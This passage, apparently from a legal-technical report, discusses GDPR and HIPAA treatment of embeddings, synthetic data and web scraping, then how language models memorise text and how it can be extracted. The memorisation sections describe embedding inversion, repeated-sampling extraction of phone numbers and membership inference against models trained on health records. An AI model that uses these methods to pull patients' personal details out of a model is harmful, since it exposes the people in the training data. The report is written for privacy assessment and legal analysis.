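In the EU, the developer's copy is personal data if the developer can realistically identify patients, the same test that applies to the independent institute that received the coded note. According to Cornelißen, the Council's October position would write this test into a new Article 25a. Pseudonymised data would not be personal for a third party that cannot identify anyone, but passing it to someone who can would count as processing personal data. The GDPR would still apply in every case to contractors acting for the hospital.

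### Embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred or a few thousand, that a model computes to represent a text or image. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Hospitals can use embeddings to search for notes that resemble a given one, and developers use them to sort or select training data. Software usually compares two lists $a$ and $b$ by their cosine similarity,

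$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert},$$

which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

There are two ways to recover information from a stored embedding, and the simpler is to guess. Someone who can use the same embedding model can compute embeddings for "Edith Harlow has Erdheim–Chester disease" and thousands of other sentences, then see which is closest to the stored one. A hash of her record number is vulnerable to the same kind of guessing.

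The other way is to train a second model to turn embeddings back into text. John Morris, who later led the DIRI experiment on matching de-identified notes to patients, did this with three colleagues in 2023. Their method recovered 92% of 32-token passages word for word. Longer passages are harder to recover, but Mrs Harlow's note is not much longer than that.

An embedding of her note is therefore personal data for anyone who can use the model that produced it, and many embedding models are public. Someone who has only the numbers, and can't find out which model they came from, may hold anonymous data. If each embedding is stored with a patient's code, the rules on pseudonymised data apply to it. Face recognition programs also compute an embedding of each face. Because these embeddings are meant to tell people apart, they are biometric data.

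Neither the Privacy Rule nor OCR's 2012 guidance mentions embeddings. But PHI can be in any form, and OCR treats an unkeyed hash of an identifier as an identifier, so a hospital should treat embeddings of its original notes as PHI. If it de-identifies the notes before embedding them, the embeddings can't reveal more about a patient than the de-identified text does.

### Synthetic data

Synthetic data are invented records meant to resemble real ones. If a programmer writes them from general knowledge, they are neither personal data nor PHI. More often, a developer fits a model to real records and uses it to generate new ones, which may repeat facts about the people in the real records.

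The Board's draft on anonymisation treats this kind of synthetic data as a summary of correlations in the original records. Someone who already knows a few facts about a person may use the summary to learn another. Suppose the EU hospital generates 40,000 synthetic records from its real ones. Mrs Harlow was its only patient with Erdheim–Chester disease, so every synthetic patient with that disease stays for about 12 days, as she did. A friend who knows her diagnosis could infer the length of her stay, so for that friend the file fails the No Inference criterion, as the table of average stays by diagnosis did.

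An inference about a person does not make a dataset personal data about them if the inference does not depend on their own record. In the Board's example, a bank learns from old loans that people with certain attributes often fail to repay, and infers that a new applicant, who was never in the loan data, is a high risk.

Revealing that a person was in the original data can also be a problem. In the Board's example, someone can infer from a file based on a rowing club's members that Alex belongs to the club. If the original data came from an HIV clinic, the same inference would reveal a diagnosis.

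A generator will sometimes produce a record that matches a real patient by chance. This matters less if nobody can tell which records match. The Board applies the same reasoning to a method that infers every employee's salary but gets only one right, when the person using it doesn't know which.

Before releasing synthetic data, the hospital can delete rare diagnoses or merge them into broader groups. Under the GDPR, it still needs a legal basis for building the generator from real records. Under HIPAA, building the generator is a use of PHI and must be a permitted one. The synthetic data is probably not PHI if it does not identify a real patient, but an expert determination would be safer than the safe harbour, which does not address copied patterns.

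| Training set | GDPR | HIPAA |
|---|---|---|
| Scraped web text | Personal data, unless the developer can separate the pages about people | Not PHI for an ordinary developer, possibly PHI for a hospital that scrapes health posts |
| Scraped images | Personal data if a face, caption or metadata makes someone identifiable | As for web text, even if the image shows a leaked medical record |
| Hospital records | Personal data for the hospital, and for others who can identify patients | PHI for the hospital and its business associates until de-identified; does not bind an independent developer |
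| Embeddings | Personal data if the original was and the holder can use the embedding model | PHI if a hospital makes them from PHI, but not if it de-identifies the notes first |
| Synthetic data | Anonymous if nothing specific about a person depends on that person's record | Probably not PHI if no real patient is identifiable |

### What the Board asks of developers who scrape

A general web crawl always contains personal data, so a developer who falls under the GDPR needs to justify collecting it. On 7 July 2026 the Board adopted a draft of *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The draft covers private organisations that scrape the web for training data, pay someone else to do it, or reuse a dataset that others have scraped. It does not cover an organisation's use of its own data, such as Meta's use of its users' posts.

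Responsibility depends on who makes the decisions. Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a scraper who follows the developer's documented instructions is a processor. If the two agree on the collection criteria, they are joint controllers. A developer who obtains a finished dataset is a separate controller, responsible for its own use of the data.

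The developer should collect only the data it needs. Before scraping, it should consider whether synthetic data would do, define what it is looking for, and set filters to exclude categories of data it does not want. It should leave out websites that contain such data because of how they are structured, which would presumably include patient forums, and websites that clearly oppose scraping. After scraping, it can filter for patterns such as telephone numbers, and delete, pseudonymise or replace any matches.

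CommonPool shows how a developer can miss a website's objection. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers should not access on a site. But the pages in CommonPool date from 2014 to 2022, before many sites used the file to keep out AI developers, and the tool that downloads the images does not check it. Of the 2.7 million links in the audit sample that no longer worked, 19% failed because the site refused access. A developer who respects objections therefore has to check for them again when downloading the images.

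**Informing people.** The Board accepts that a scraper may be able to rely on the GDPR's exception for disproportionate effort instead of contacting people individually. According to Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, the developer must still publish a detailed notice and let people opt out before collection. To opt out, Mrs Harlow would have to know that the developer exists, find the notice and guess that her daughter's blog is among the sites to be scraped.

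**Legitimate interest.** Reed Smith reads the draft as ruling out consent for most large-scale scraping, which leaves legitimate interest as the legal basis. It has three conditions: the developer or a third party must be pursuing a legitimate interest, the developer must need the personal data for that purpose, and the interests and rights of the people in the data must not outweigh that interest.

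For the daughter's blog post, the first condition is easy to meet, because building a language model is a lawful aim. The second is harder, because the developer may need billions of ordinary pages but does not need a stranger's diagnosis, so it should at least have tried to filter out pages that contain one. On the third, Mrs Harlow did not publish the note and could not have expected a company to train on it. The developer can improve its position by excluding health sites, deleting personal data quickly, honouring objections, and reducing the risk that the model reproduces its training data. It can't assess ten billion pages individually, so in practice it has to assess the whole collection together with its safeguards. The Board does not accept one general assessment for all scraping, according to IAPP's *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR*.

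Processing her diagnosis also requires an exception under Article 9. The Board thinks the ruling on search engines in *GC v CNIL* can help with sensitive data collected incidentally, but only if the developer takes measures to prevent both collecting and spreading it.

Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026) praises the Board for admitting in its draft that a developer may not know what data it has collected and cannot easily make a model unlearn it, but criticises the Board for not always adjusting its requirements to match. The criticism is fair for requests that arrive after training, since a developer can't easily remove Mrs Harlow's note from a model. It is less persuasive for the filters, because the difficulty of undoing mistakes is a good reason to take more care before training.

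### Article 88c

The Commission's Digital Omnibus would add an Article 88c to the GDPR, under which developing and operating AI could count as a legitimate interest, subject to the necessity and balancing tests. Developers would also have to provide safeguards, including data minimisation, transparency and an unconditional right to object (Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*).

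Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the member states explicitly opposed the proposed article in their compromise text of 15 April 2026. By October they had accepted it as Article 88 bis.

Helen McEntee, the Irish minister who presented the October position, said it would "simplify and streamline the EU's digital rulebook" while keeping high standards of privacy (The Brussels Times). The more specific argument for the article is legal certainty. Developers already rely on legitimate interest, but Cornelißen notes that lawyers dispute whether they can. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes the article as a real gain and argues that uncertainty about the legal basis has held back AI development in Europe.

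noyb calls the Council's version "digital expropriation". It argues that the text would make almost any processing "in the context of AI" lawful automatically, including the use of decades-old chats and of data about people who were never the company's customers. It expects large American companies to benefit most, because they hold the most data. It also objects that the Commission proposed the change without assessing its effect on fundamental rights.

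The two sides disagree mainly about whether the balancing test would remain. Cornelißen reads the Council's text as keeping it, because the article refers to the existing legal basis, which includes the test. If that is right, noyb is wrong to say "automatically", and a court could still decide that a patient's interests outweigh a developer's. The article would still help developers, because nobody could argue any longer that training on strangers' data is not a legitimate aim. Even then, noyb's point about old data would hold, because the balancing test would be the main protection for someone who wrote a post in 2008, and few people take such a case to court.

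The Council also appears to have weakened the right to object. According to noyb and Cornelißen, its text refers to Article 21 of the GDPR, under which people must give reasons connected with their own situation and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds. The law firm Osborne Clarke argues in *Digital Regulation* that the Commission's unconditional right would be hard to apply. For example, an employer that uses AI agents for everyday work could not keep one employee's data out of them.

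That is a good argument about operating AI systems but a poor one about scraping, because a developer can add a name or web address to its exclusion list before the next crawl without asking for reasons. The Council could have kept the unconditional right for training and applied Article 21 to everything else.

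## What models memorise and what can be extracted

Deleting a training set does not change a model trained on it. Whether Mrs Harlow's note still matters after the developer deletes it depends on how much of it the weights retain and how easily someone could extract that text.

### Why a model stores text

Training lowers a model's loss mostly by teaching it patterns that many passages share. Where no pattern helps, the loss falls only if the model stores the passage itself. For example, if each of the seven digits in Mrs Harlow's record number is a token, a model with no information about the number gives each correct digit a probability of 0.1, for a total loss of 7 × ln 10, or about 16. If training raises each probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.7. Given the words that precede the number, the model will then print it correctly about 48% of the time.

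A model can memorise only a limited amount of data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random sequences of tokens, which contain no patterns, so the models could reduce their loss only by memorising the sequences. The models stored up to about 3.6 bits per weight, and adding more data did not raise this. Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits, based on invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits from its own random-data experiment. Such experiments can underestimate capacity, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data.

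Even at 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can store only about 3.6 gigabytes. The training text of one such model takes up about 7 terabytes, so the model can't contain a copy of all of it. But this limit doesn't protect any particular person, because a random seven-digit number contains only about 23 bits. Storing Mrs Harlow's record number would take six or seven weights on the highest estimate of capacity and about thirty on the lowest.

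Larger models are more likely to memorise passages from their training data, and any model is more likely to memorise a passage that is repeated there. Longer prompts make memorised passages easier to extract.

**Repetition.** Developers usually delete exact copies of a text before training, partly to reduce memorisation. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, tested whether near-copies also add to memorisation. They wrote artificial passages of 100 tokens, added a random half of them to the training data along with altered copies, and measured how easily they could tell which passages they had added. In the models they compared, a copy with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced contributed 60% to 65% as much to memorisation as an exact copy. With half the tokens replaced, it contributed 13% to 19% as much. They also searched a large public training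 set whose makers had already removed duplicate documents. A sequence with 1,000 exact copies had on average another 3,000 copies that differed in about a tenth of their tokens.

Hospital notes contain many near-copies because doctors often carry a patient's history forward from one note to the next. A model is therefore more likely to memorise details about a patient with twenty admissions than about a patient with one. KC and colleagues list both rare and repeated sequences among those that models tend to memorise. A sequence can be both, since an unusual name and address may be rare in the language as a whole but appear on fifty pages of the training set.

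**Model size and prompt length.** Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, compared two models trained further on medical texts. Given 50 tokens from a clinical guideline, the version with 7 billion weights reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens of the original in 10% of cases, and the version with 70 billion did so in 22%. They also fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale. It reproduced 30 consecutive tokens of a record 2% of the time when given 50 tokens of it, and 28% of the time when given 500. Some of this was ordinary medical phrasing, since the same model before fine-tuning reproduced 30 consecutive tokens 7% of the time with the longer prompt.

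### Extraction, inference and invention

Legal texts often treat four different events as one.

| Event | Example | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim extraction | Given "Edith Harlow, aged 91, of", the model continues "12 Mill Lane" | The output matches a training passage and is too specific to guess |
| Membership inference | Someone who already has the note works out that it was in the training set | The model's loss on the note is lower than it would be without training on it |
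| Attribute inference | Given her age and test results, the model predicts a rare blood disorder | The prediction is correct, and a model trained without her note would not make it |
| Invention | The model states that Mrs Harlow once went to prison | The statement is false |

The test for attribute inference compares what can be inferred about a person from a model trained with their record and from one trained without it. The European Data Protection Board makes the same comparison for datasets.

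A model can invent a conviction for someone who was never in the training set, because invention does not require memorisation. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models as Personal Data* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) mentions complaints that OpenAI failed to ensure the accuracy of personal data in ChatGPT. Extraction experiments do not measure how common such errors are, because they count only outputs that match the training data.

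### Extraction from open models

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated a large amount of text with OpenAI's GPT-2 and selected the passages that looked memorised. Hundreds were word-for-word copies of its training data, and some contained names and contact details. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Carlini and others extracted far more, including from ChatGPT. These experiments showed that extraction was possible, but the models are now old and the results don't measure how likely a particular text is to be extracted.

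Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download for memorised text from each of 200 books. They took overlapping stretches of 100 tokens from each book, gave the model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a stretch as extracted if the probability was at least 1 in 1,000. This threshold is strict because it requires an average probability of about 87% per token, which a model rarely reaches on text it has not stored.

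Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of a few, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given the first few words of the Harry Potter book, the model reproduced nearly the whole text. An average over the 200 books would not have shown these cases.

Exact matching also misses outputs that differ from the original by a word or a comma, though a patient's address is just as revealing with a comma missing. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) reports that when small differences were allowed, the share of Wikipedia sequences that could be extracted from the OLMo 2 32B model rose from 1.42% to 2.57%. For some sequences, the probability of extraction rose from zero to more than 85%.

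### One phone number and a thousand attempts

Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose that, when someone asks for a particular woman's phone number, a model gives the right one once in 1,000 attempts on average. The probability that 1,000 independent attempts all fail is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%. The probability of getting the number at least once is therefore

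$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

About 2,300 attempts raise the chance of extraction to 90%. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) checked this formula by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results matched it.

Extraction can be unlikely in a single attempt but likely over an afternoon of attempts with a simple script. A claim that extraction is unlikely therefore means little unless it states how many attempts it covers, including those by other users. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and 100,000 people each ask once, about 100 of them will receive the number.

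The attack is harder when the person asking can't tell which of 1,000 answers is correct, particularly if the wrong answers are all plausible. But as Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues point out, people can often verify a phone or credit card number by other means, for instance by ringing the phone number.

The example also shows that a rare output can be good evidence of storage. If the asker knows the area code and the model has no information about the other seven digits, it would produce them correctly by chance about once in ten million attempts. Producing them once in 1,000 attempts is 10,000 times the chance rate.

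Many published extraction tests make only one attempt, with the model always choosing the most probable next token. In one case that Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues describe, this kind of test failed because the correct 37th token was the second most probable. With ordinary random sampling, the model reproduced the whole passage 16% of the time.

### Detecting who was in the training set

Membership inference uses the fact that a model usually has a lower loss on text it was trained on. A low loss may only mean that the text is easy to predict, so the strongest attacks train many *reference models*, some with a given record and some without. They then compare the target model's loss on that record with the reference models' losses.

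Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 reference models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights. They scored the membership inference attack by the probability that it ranks a random member of the training set above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions, but rose to 0.80 when they trained on the same data ten times. Larger models were more vulnerable to the attack when the amount of training data was fixed, but not consistently when it grew with the model.

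Morris and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion with a simpler attack that uses only the loss. They predict that this attack does no better than guessing for the average record when a model is trained on at least 100 tokens per weight, which they say is true of all current language models. Their result conflicts less than it seems to with that of Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, who used a stronger attack and about 20 training tokens per weight and also found limited success.

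Membership inference and extraction don't always identify the same records. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues took the 1,000 passages that their attack ranked as most likely to be in the training data. Of these, 713 were, but even the easiest of those 713 to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An attacker can therefore infer that a record was in the training set even when the model is unlikely to reproduce it.

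The 713 also depends on what proportion of the candidates were members. In that experiment half were, so guessing would have found about 500. If only 1% had been members, an attack with the same rates of hits and false alarms would have been right about only one in forty of the records it identified as members. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) concludes for this reason, among others, that researchers have overstated the attack's success, but that it remains useful for ranking records by how exposed they are. In medicine the proportion of members can be high. For example, someone who knows that a patient attended a small clinic, and that the clinic trained a model on most of its records, can infer without an attack that the patient's record was probably used.

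### Models trained on health records

Li and colleagues did not de-identify the Yale records before fine-tuning, so that they could see what the model would reproduce. In 10,000 outputs they confirmed 3,192 pieces of identifying information, of which 2,212 were dates or ages, 901 were names and 79 were locations. Many of the ages and doctors' names identify no patient, so the total is not a count of identified patients. Memorisation rose sharply by the third or fourth pass through the data, while the model's diagnoses kept improving until the seventh, so stopping training before performance declines does not prevent memorisation.

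Other health models work on coded events, such as diagnoses and test results, instead of text. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tested one trained on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of de-identified American hospital records. They counted the patients for whom the model produced a sensitive diagnosis in more than 30% of its attempts. There were none when the model was given only basic facts such as age. When it was given the first 50 codes in a record, there were 202 in the mental health category, and the model was right about 72% of them.

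Much of this was probably medical inference. In one case the model predicted HIV after a very low count of a type of immune cell, as a doctor might. In another it predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old when the prompt gave little more than a history of falls. Tonekaboni and colleagues flagged that case for further investigation.

*Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues, 2026) separated recall from inference by comparing patients in the training set with similar patients kept out of it. The model used the coded records of 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients. The researchers chose 300 patients with depression from each group and gave the model just enough of each record to make it unique, leaving out the depression diagnosis. The model produced the diagnosis in 16.4% of attempts for the training patients and 16.8% for the others,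 so training on a patient's record did not help the model produce the diagnosis.

They then trained a second model after adding a random label, A or B, to each patient's record. Medical knowledge can't predict a random label, so the model could only do better than guessing by memorising the labels. It scored 0.55 for training patients, where 0.5 is guessing. A model they deliberately overtrained on only 1,000 patients scored 1.00.

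These results look very different from the Yale ones, probably in large part because of the difference in scale. The Yale model had about 800,000 weights for each record it was fine-tuned on, while Stibbe and colleagues' model had about 220 for each patient. A hospital that fine-tunes a large language model on a few thousand notes is much closer to the Yale case.

### Averages and failed attacks

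Suppose an attack recovers 20 of a hospital's 200,000 notes, a success rate of 0.01%. If those notes belong to 20 of the 40 patients with the rarest diseases, the rate for that group is 50%. Testers can see this only if they report results separately for such groups or for each patient. Tonekaboni and colleagues recommend separate tests for patients with rare diagnoses and for those over 85, two groups that include Mrs Harlow, partly because a leaked fact is easier to connect to these patients.

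A successful extraction attack proves memorisation only if the model could not have produced the output without training on the record. Morris and colleagues found that, once they removed duplicates and the training set was large enough, their models completed unseen passages as often as training passages, so all the apparent extraction was ordinary prediction. Extracting a long passage or a random number is much better evidence of memorisation than extracting a common phrase.

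A failed attack shows only that one method did not recover the data with the prompts and number of attempts used. The failure is more informative if the researchers have also shown that the method works on a model known to have memorised its data, as Stibbe and colleagues did with their 1,000 patients. They still warn that their result on depression does not rule out memorisation, because their prompts were short and the diagnosis may come later in a record than the model's output reached.

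The result of an extraction test depends on the number of attempts as well as the method. To have a 95% chance of seeing an output that the model produces on average once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts. If the EU hospital asks its model for Mrs Harlow's address only 100 times, a model that gives it at that rate will pass the test about 90% of the time.

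## Whether model weights are personal data

If the EU hospital fine-tunes a language model on its discharge notes and then deletes the training copy, it still holds the model's weights, a file of several billion numbers. If that file is personal data, the hospital needs a legal basis to keep it, run it or share it with another hospital, and Mrs Harlow has rights over it. If it is not, the GDPR does not apply to the file, but still covers any patient details that staff type into the model and anything the model prints about a real person.

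The argument that the weights are personal data has three premises:

1. During training, the model memorised information about an identifiable person.
2. Someone can recover that information by means reasonably likely to be used.
3. It makes no legal difference that the model holds the information in weights instead of text.

Nolte and colleagues at the University of Tübingen defend this argument for language models. Denmark's data protection authority had rejected its conclusion in October 2023, and Hamburg's did so in July 2024 in *Large Language Models and Personal Data*. The European Data Protection Board took an intermediate position in December 2024.

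### Whether the model memorised anything

A chatbot that names a person has not necessarily memorised anything about them. The law firm VISCHER (2024) points out that identifying details in an answer may come from the user's prompt, from a web search the chatbot ran, or from the model itself. If a user asks for a love letter to Amelia Smith from Manchester, almost any model will include her name. The Hamburg Commissioner notes that a model's output can also match its training data by coincidence.

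The first premise therefore needs evidence about the particular model, and such evidence exists for some models. The model that researchers fine-tuned on Yale inpatient records printed names from those records. Other models can memorise very little. A formula with thirty weights that predicts readmissions, fitted to 200,000 patients, can hold almost no information about any one of them.

The Danish authority compared a model to a statistical report, which is not personal data if it contains only conclusions and aggregated figures. The comparison fits the readmission formula well, fits language models less well, and fails for k-nearest neighbours, a method that classifies a new patient by looking up the most similar patients in its training data. As Nolte and colleagues note, the training records are part of a k-nearest neighbours model, so a hospital that shares the model also shares the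 records.

A language model can be personal data even if it is a kind of statistical report. The European Data Protection Board's 2026 draft on anonymisation treats AI models like synthetic data and warns that advanced techniques can extract data from supposedly anonymous models. If someone prompts a model with what they know about a person and gets specific, meaningful new information, the model fails the draft's No Inference criterion.

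The draft's comparison with and without one person's record also works for models. The MIMIC-IV experiment on depression made nearly the same comparison and found almost no difference. On that result alone, the weights would not be personal data about the patients' depression.

### Whether anyone could get it out

The Hamburg Commissioner gives three reasons to doubt the second premise. Extraction usually takes a targeted attack, which requires expertise and time the average user lacks. An attacker also needs the training data to tell real extracts from invented text, and developers rarely publish it. Finally, an attack that deliberately bypasses a developer's safeguards may be a crime in Germany, and under *Breyer* a means that the law prohibits is not reasonably likely to be used to identify someone.

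The first reason was stronger in 2024 than it is now. The paper cites an attack on ChatGPT that cost about $200 in queries, but argues that this figure excludes the skilled labour and the nine terabytes of text the researchers used for checking. However, typing the start of a passage into a downloadable model takes no special skill, and that was enough to make Llama 3.1 70B reproduce most of a Harry Potter novel. According to the Board's draft, most known re-identification techniques need limited resources.

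The second reason rests on a confusion between two tasks. Measuring how much a model has memorised requires the training data, but someone who wants one woman's phone number can check the number a model gives by calling it. The objection has some force when the information is hard to check, such as the date of an operation.

The third reason depends on who runs the model. Section 202a of the German criminal code, which the Commissioner cites, punishes people who get past protection to reach data not meant for them. It could plausibly cover someone who tricks a hosted chatbot into ignoring its filters. It seems unlikely to cover someone who downloads published weights and prompts the model on their laptop, since nobody has protected those weights from them.

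For most people in a web crawl, though, the Commissioner's conclusion is probably right on the facts. A model is unlikely to reproduce a page that appears once among ten billion. The second premise holds mainly for people whose details appear on many pages, and for people in small datasets used to fine-tune a large model.

### Whether storage as weights matters

The Hamburg Commissioner's main argument is about the third premise. If it is right, the means of extraction don't matter. A language model splits the name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and training adjusts how strongly each token follows others. "Mü" is often followed by "ller", but in other contexts by "he", which makes "Mühe", the German word for effort. The Commissioner concludes that the weights record patterns of language and contain no information about a woman called Mia Müller.

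The paper then compares tokens with the data at issue in Court of Justice cases, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle numbers. Each of those served to link something to a specific person or that person's property. Single tokens and the mathematical relations between them have no such function, so on this view they do not "relate to" anyone.

The argument's weakness is that it examines the pieces one at a time. The note relates to Mrs Harlow even though no single letter in it does. A model also predicts from much more than the previous token. If the words "Edith Harlow, aged 91, of" make "12 Mill Lane" by far the most probable continuation, and a model trained without her note would continue differently, then the weights together contain her address. Because the information is about her, its content links it to her, and the Court has never required the data to work as an identifier.

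Nolte and colleagues give four replies:

- The format of information is irrelevant under the GDPR. Nobody can read an MP3 or JPEG file directly, yet a recording of someone's voice is personal data.
- Unlike a statistical report, a model can be queried with a person's name.
- Information can be personal data without being accurate, so a partly garbled answer still counts.
- They used an editing tool on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, to change its answer about the surname of the US president from "Trump" to "Macron". They argue that a fact someone can locate and alter must be in the model.

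The first and third replies seem right, and the third follows from the Court's case law on false information. The fourth shows only that models store some facts about people, which few would now dispute. It doesn't show whether they store Mrs Harlow's address, because its example, the president's surname, appears on millions of pages. The team chose that example to avoid exposing a less well-known person.

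The Commissioner anticipated the comparison with encrypted files and answered that a key restores the whole text of an encrypted file, whereas no key restores a model's training data. This difference is a good reason not to treat the weights as a copy of the training set, but the definition of personal data doesn't require that everything be recoverable. If a fire destroys a hospital's archive except for one patient's folder, the hospital still holds that patient's data.

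A further difficulty for the Hamburg view is that millions of people get correct dates of birth for politicians, athletes and actors by asking chatbots ordinary questions, without attacking the model. The Commissioner answers that the model creates each output afresh and that the GDPR applies to the output. This protects the person whenever someone asks, but it doesn't explain where the date came from if the chatbot did not search the web.

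### The Board's test

In September 2024 Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The Board answered on 17 December, in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), that such models cannot always be considered anonymous, because information from the training set may remain "absorbed" in the weights, and that authorities have to examine each model.

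Some models fail at once. A model that someone has fine-tuned on recordings of one person to imitate their voice is not anonymous, nor is one designed to answer questions about specific people with personal data from its training. For the rest, a model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person whose data went into it:

1. that someone could extract personal data about them directly from the weights, including by probabilistic methods, and
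2. that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not.

Both must be judged against all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. As with datasets, the test covers every person, so a model fails it if someone could realistically extract even one patient's note. The test also covers direct access to the weights, so a filter that removes names from a chatbot's answers reduces the risk from queries but not from a stolen copy of the weights.

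The Board lists the kinds of evidence that authorities can consider. None of them is decisive by itself.

| Evidence | What an authority looks for |
|---|---|
| Sources | Steps to avoid collecting personal data, and sources left out as unsuitable |
| Preparation | Anonymised or pseudonymised data, or reasons for using neither; filters |
| Training method | Techniques that discourage memorisation, and above all differential privacy |
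| Outputs | Measures that make personal data less likely to appear in answers |
| Audits | Reviews of the code, and theoretical analysis of the chosen measures |
| Attack tests | Membership and attribute inference, theft of data, reproduction of training text, and attempts to reconstruct training records |
| Documents | Risk assessments, advice from the data protection officer, the amount of training data per weight, who ran the tests and what they found |

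The Opinion says that passing a test against known attacks is evidence only that the model resists those attacks. How much testing an authority expects depends on who can access the model. A model that only a hospital's staff can use faces fewer likely attackers than one that anyone can download.

The Board also puts the burden of proof on the developer. If an authority can't confirm from the documents that the developer took effective measures to anonymise the model, it can find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if no one has extracted personal data from the model. This is useful in practice because authorities rarely have the staff to test a large model for extraction themselves. It is also hard on small developers, who may have an anonymous model but lack the budget to prove it.

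Nolte and colleagues think that most language models will fail the test, which they say sets "a very high bar to clear". This seems right for general chatbots, if only because they can state facts about celebrities. Those facts relate to identified people and came from the training data, even if, as a developer might argue, they appear in so many sources that no single person's records matter.

Other German authorities have moved away from Hamburg's position. Baden-Württemberg's authority noted in October 2024 that a person may be identifiable from the numbers that encode data, so a provider has to assess whether third parties could obtain personal data as output (A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*). In July 2025 the federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), said that language models can reproduce personal information verbatim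 from their training data, and opened a consultation on what to do about it. IAPP's *Do LLMs store personal data* calls its own title the wrong question. The Opinion is consistent with this, since its test concerns what people can get out of a model and can be applied without settling what "storing" means.

### The same weights in different hands

The Court of Justice adopted the relative view in *EDPS v SRB*, so a file can be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another, and the same can be true of a model. Suppose the hospital trains a model on coded notes, and the model memorises that patient K-5820 stayed for 12 days. The hospital has the code list, so the weights are personal data for the hospital. An independent institute that receives the weights but can't find out who K-5820 is may hold anonymous data.

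The relative view makes less difference if the hospital trained on the original notes. A model that memorises Mrs Harlow's address has usually memorised her name with it, so anyone who extracts the passage also learns who it describes. Holders then differ mainly in what they can do with the model.

| Holder | Access | Are the weights personal data for this holder? |
|---|---|---|
| The EU hospital that trained the model | Runs the weights directly and may still have the notes | Yes, if it memorised any patient's details |
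| A cloud company that stores the model for the hospital | Acts on the hospital's behalf | Yes, because the hospital's perspective counts |
| A clinic that downloads the weights | Can try any prompt, any number of times | Yes, if extraction is realistic |
| A visitor to the hospital's chatbot | Sees only the answers | The visitor holds no weights, but an answer can be personal data |

What the holder of a model already knows also matters. The Yale model reproduced part of a record far more often when given 500 tokens of it than when given 50. A clerk who has 500 tokens of Mrs Harlow's file would learn little that the file doesn't show. A friend who knows only her name and illness would learn much more from a successful prompt, but is less likely to succeed.

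Publishing the weights removes most of these differences. As with any other data, a developer has to consider who is likely to receive the weights, and anyone can download them once they are published, including journalists, criminals and a patient's neighbours. A developer that publishes a model with memorised patient details therefore can't rely on its own inability to find them.

A new attack published in a research paper can also turn anonymous weights into personal data. Anyone who still holds the weights then has a controller's duties, including a company that bought the model as anonymous.

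### Two copyright rulings

Lawyers on both sides of the data protection dispute can cite copyright rulings on whether model weights contain a song or a photograph. Two such rulings from November 2025 appear to conflict.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics. On 11 November 2025, Munich Regional Court I held that the lyrics were reproducibly contained in versions 4 and 4o of ChatGPT's models, and that this memorisation was a reproduction under copyright law (*GEMA v. OpenAI*). It ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the court found that extracting the lyrics took no deceptive prompting. OpenAI's appeal is before Munich's higher regional court. On 31 July 2026 the lower court also ruled largely in GEMA's favour against Suno, which makes an AI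 music generator, and that judgment isn't final either (*KI-Urteil* (2026)).

Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion, in the High Court in London. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith found that the model's weights "do not store an infringing copy" and are purely the product of patterns learned in training (European Audiovisual Observatory (2026)). In December 2025 a High Court judge allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy" (Tobitt (2025)). Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

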